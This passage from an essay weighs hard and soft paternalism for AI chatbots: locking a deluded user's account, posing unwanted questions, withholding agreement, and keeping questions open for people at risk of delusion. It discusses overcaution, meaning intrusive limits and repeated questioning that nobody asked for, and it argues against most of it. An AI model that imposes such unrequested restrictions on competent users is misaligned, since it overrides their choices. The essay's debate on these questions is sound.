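| It prevents more harm than it causes | Possibly |
| It is no more restrictive than necessary | No, because it also cuts him off from every unrelated use |

The lock doesn't meet the conditions set even by a philosopher who defends hard paternalism. Withheld agreement doesn't have to meet them, since they apply only to limits on liberty. Hard paternalism therefore adds only a little in practice. It would allow some unwanted questions and suggestions to a competent user, and perhaps a forcible rescue in a case like Tom's.

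Pope also lists standard objections to hard paternalism. One is that people usually know their own lives better than those who want to protect them, which applies especially well to a company that knows its user only through his messages. Arneson's argument might justify a law that a legislature passes for everyone and voters can repeal. But it gives a company no way to tell which of its users are bad choosers, and a company that guessed would sometimes treat people as incompetent because they were poor, lonely or eccentric.

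A liberal can accept the small concession Feinberg made in 1988 and still reject the rest. On that view, a chatbot should rarely ask a competent user unwanted questions, and it should stop when he repeats that he doesn't want them.

### Keeping the question open

These reasons apply most clearly once a user has a definite belief or plan. *Delusion Is Not a Bug*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, is about an earlier stage. It describes a delusion as a conviction that stabilises meaning when a person is uncertain. Because a language model produces coherent accounts without judging whether they are true, it can supply such a conviction too soon. The article recommends that chatbots leave people able "to remain uncertain long enough to think".

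This proposal would have applied to the Danish man on the day he uploaded his diary. He apparently had no delusions yet, so soft paternalism did not apply. Honesty would not have helped much either, because a psychological assessment can be too neat without containing any falsehoods. A chatbot that followed the proposal might have offered several readings of the diary, explained what would count against each, and told him that 200 pages of private writing couldn't show which was right, while leaving him free to choose the one he liked best.

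A liberal can welcome this, since it helps people think without telling them what to conclude. It also resembles the value that OpenAI calls human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

But people are entitled to stop thinking about a question. A religious convert may have spent years in doubt and be glad to be done with it. If a chatbot kept reopening the question, its developer would be imposing an ideal of open-mindedness that the convert doesn't share, which is a kind of perfectionism. The proposal can avoid this if we take "long enough" seriously. The convert has thought long enough, and so has the engineer. The chatbot can answer their questions without raising the old doubts every time.

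The proposal is harder to apply to people who are already ill. Uncertainty itself may frighten someone in the early stages of psychosis, and a chatbot that offers them five possible meanings for a passing car could make things worse. Some questions also have clear answers. If a user thinks that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, a chatbot would mislead them by replying that nobody can be sure. In OpenAI's sample reply, the chatbot flatly denies this, as it must to be honest when all the evidence is on one side.

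The proposal covers how a chatbot words its answers and when it withholds agreement. It does not support more intrusive measures, such as a company locking a deluded man's account, which would leave him as certain as before.
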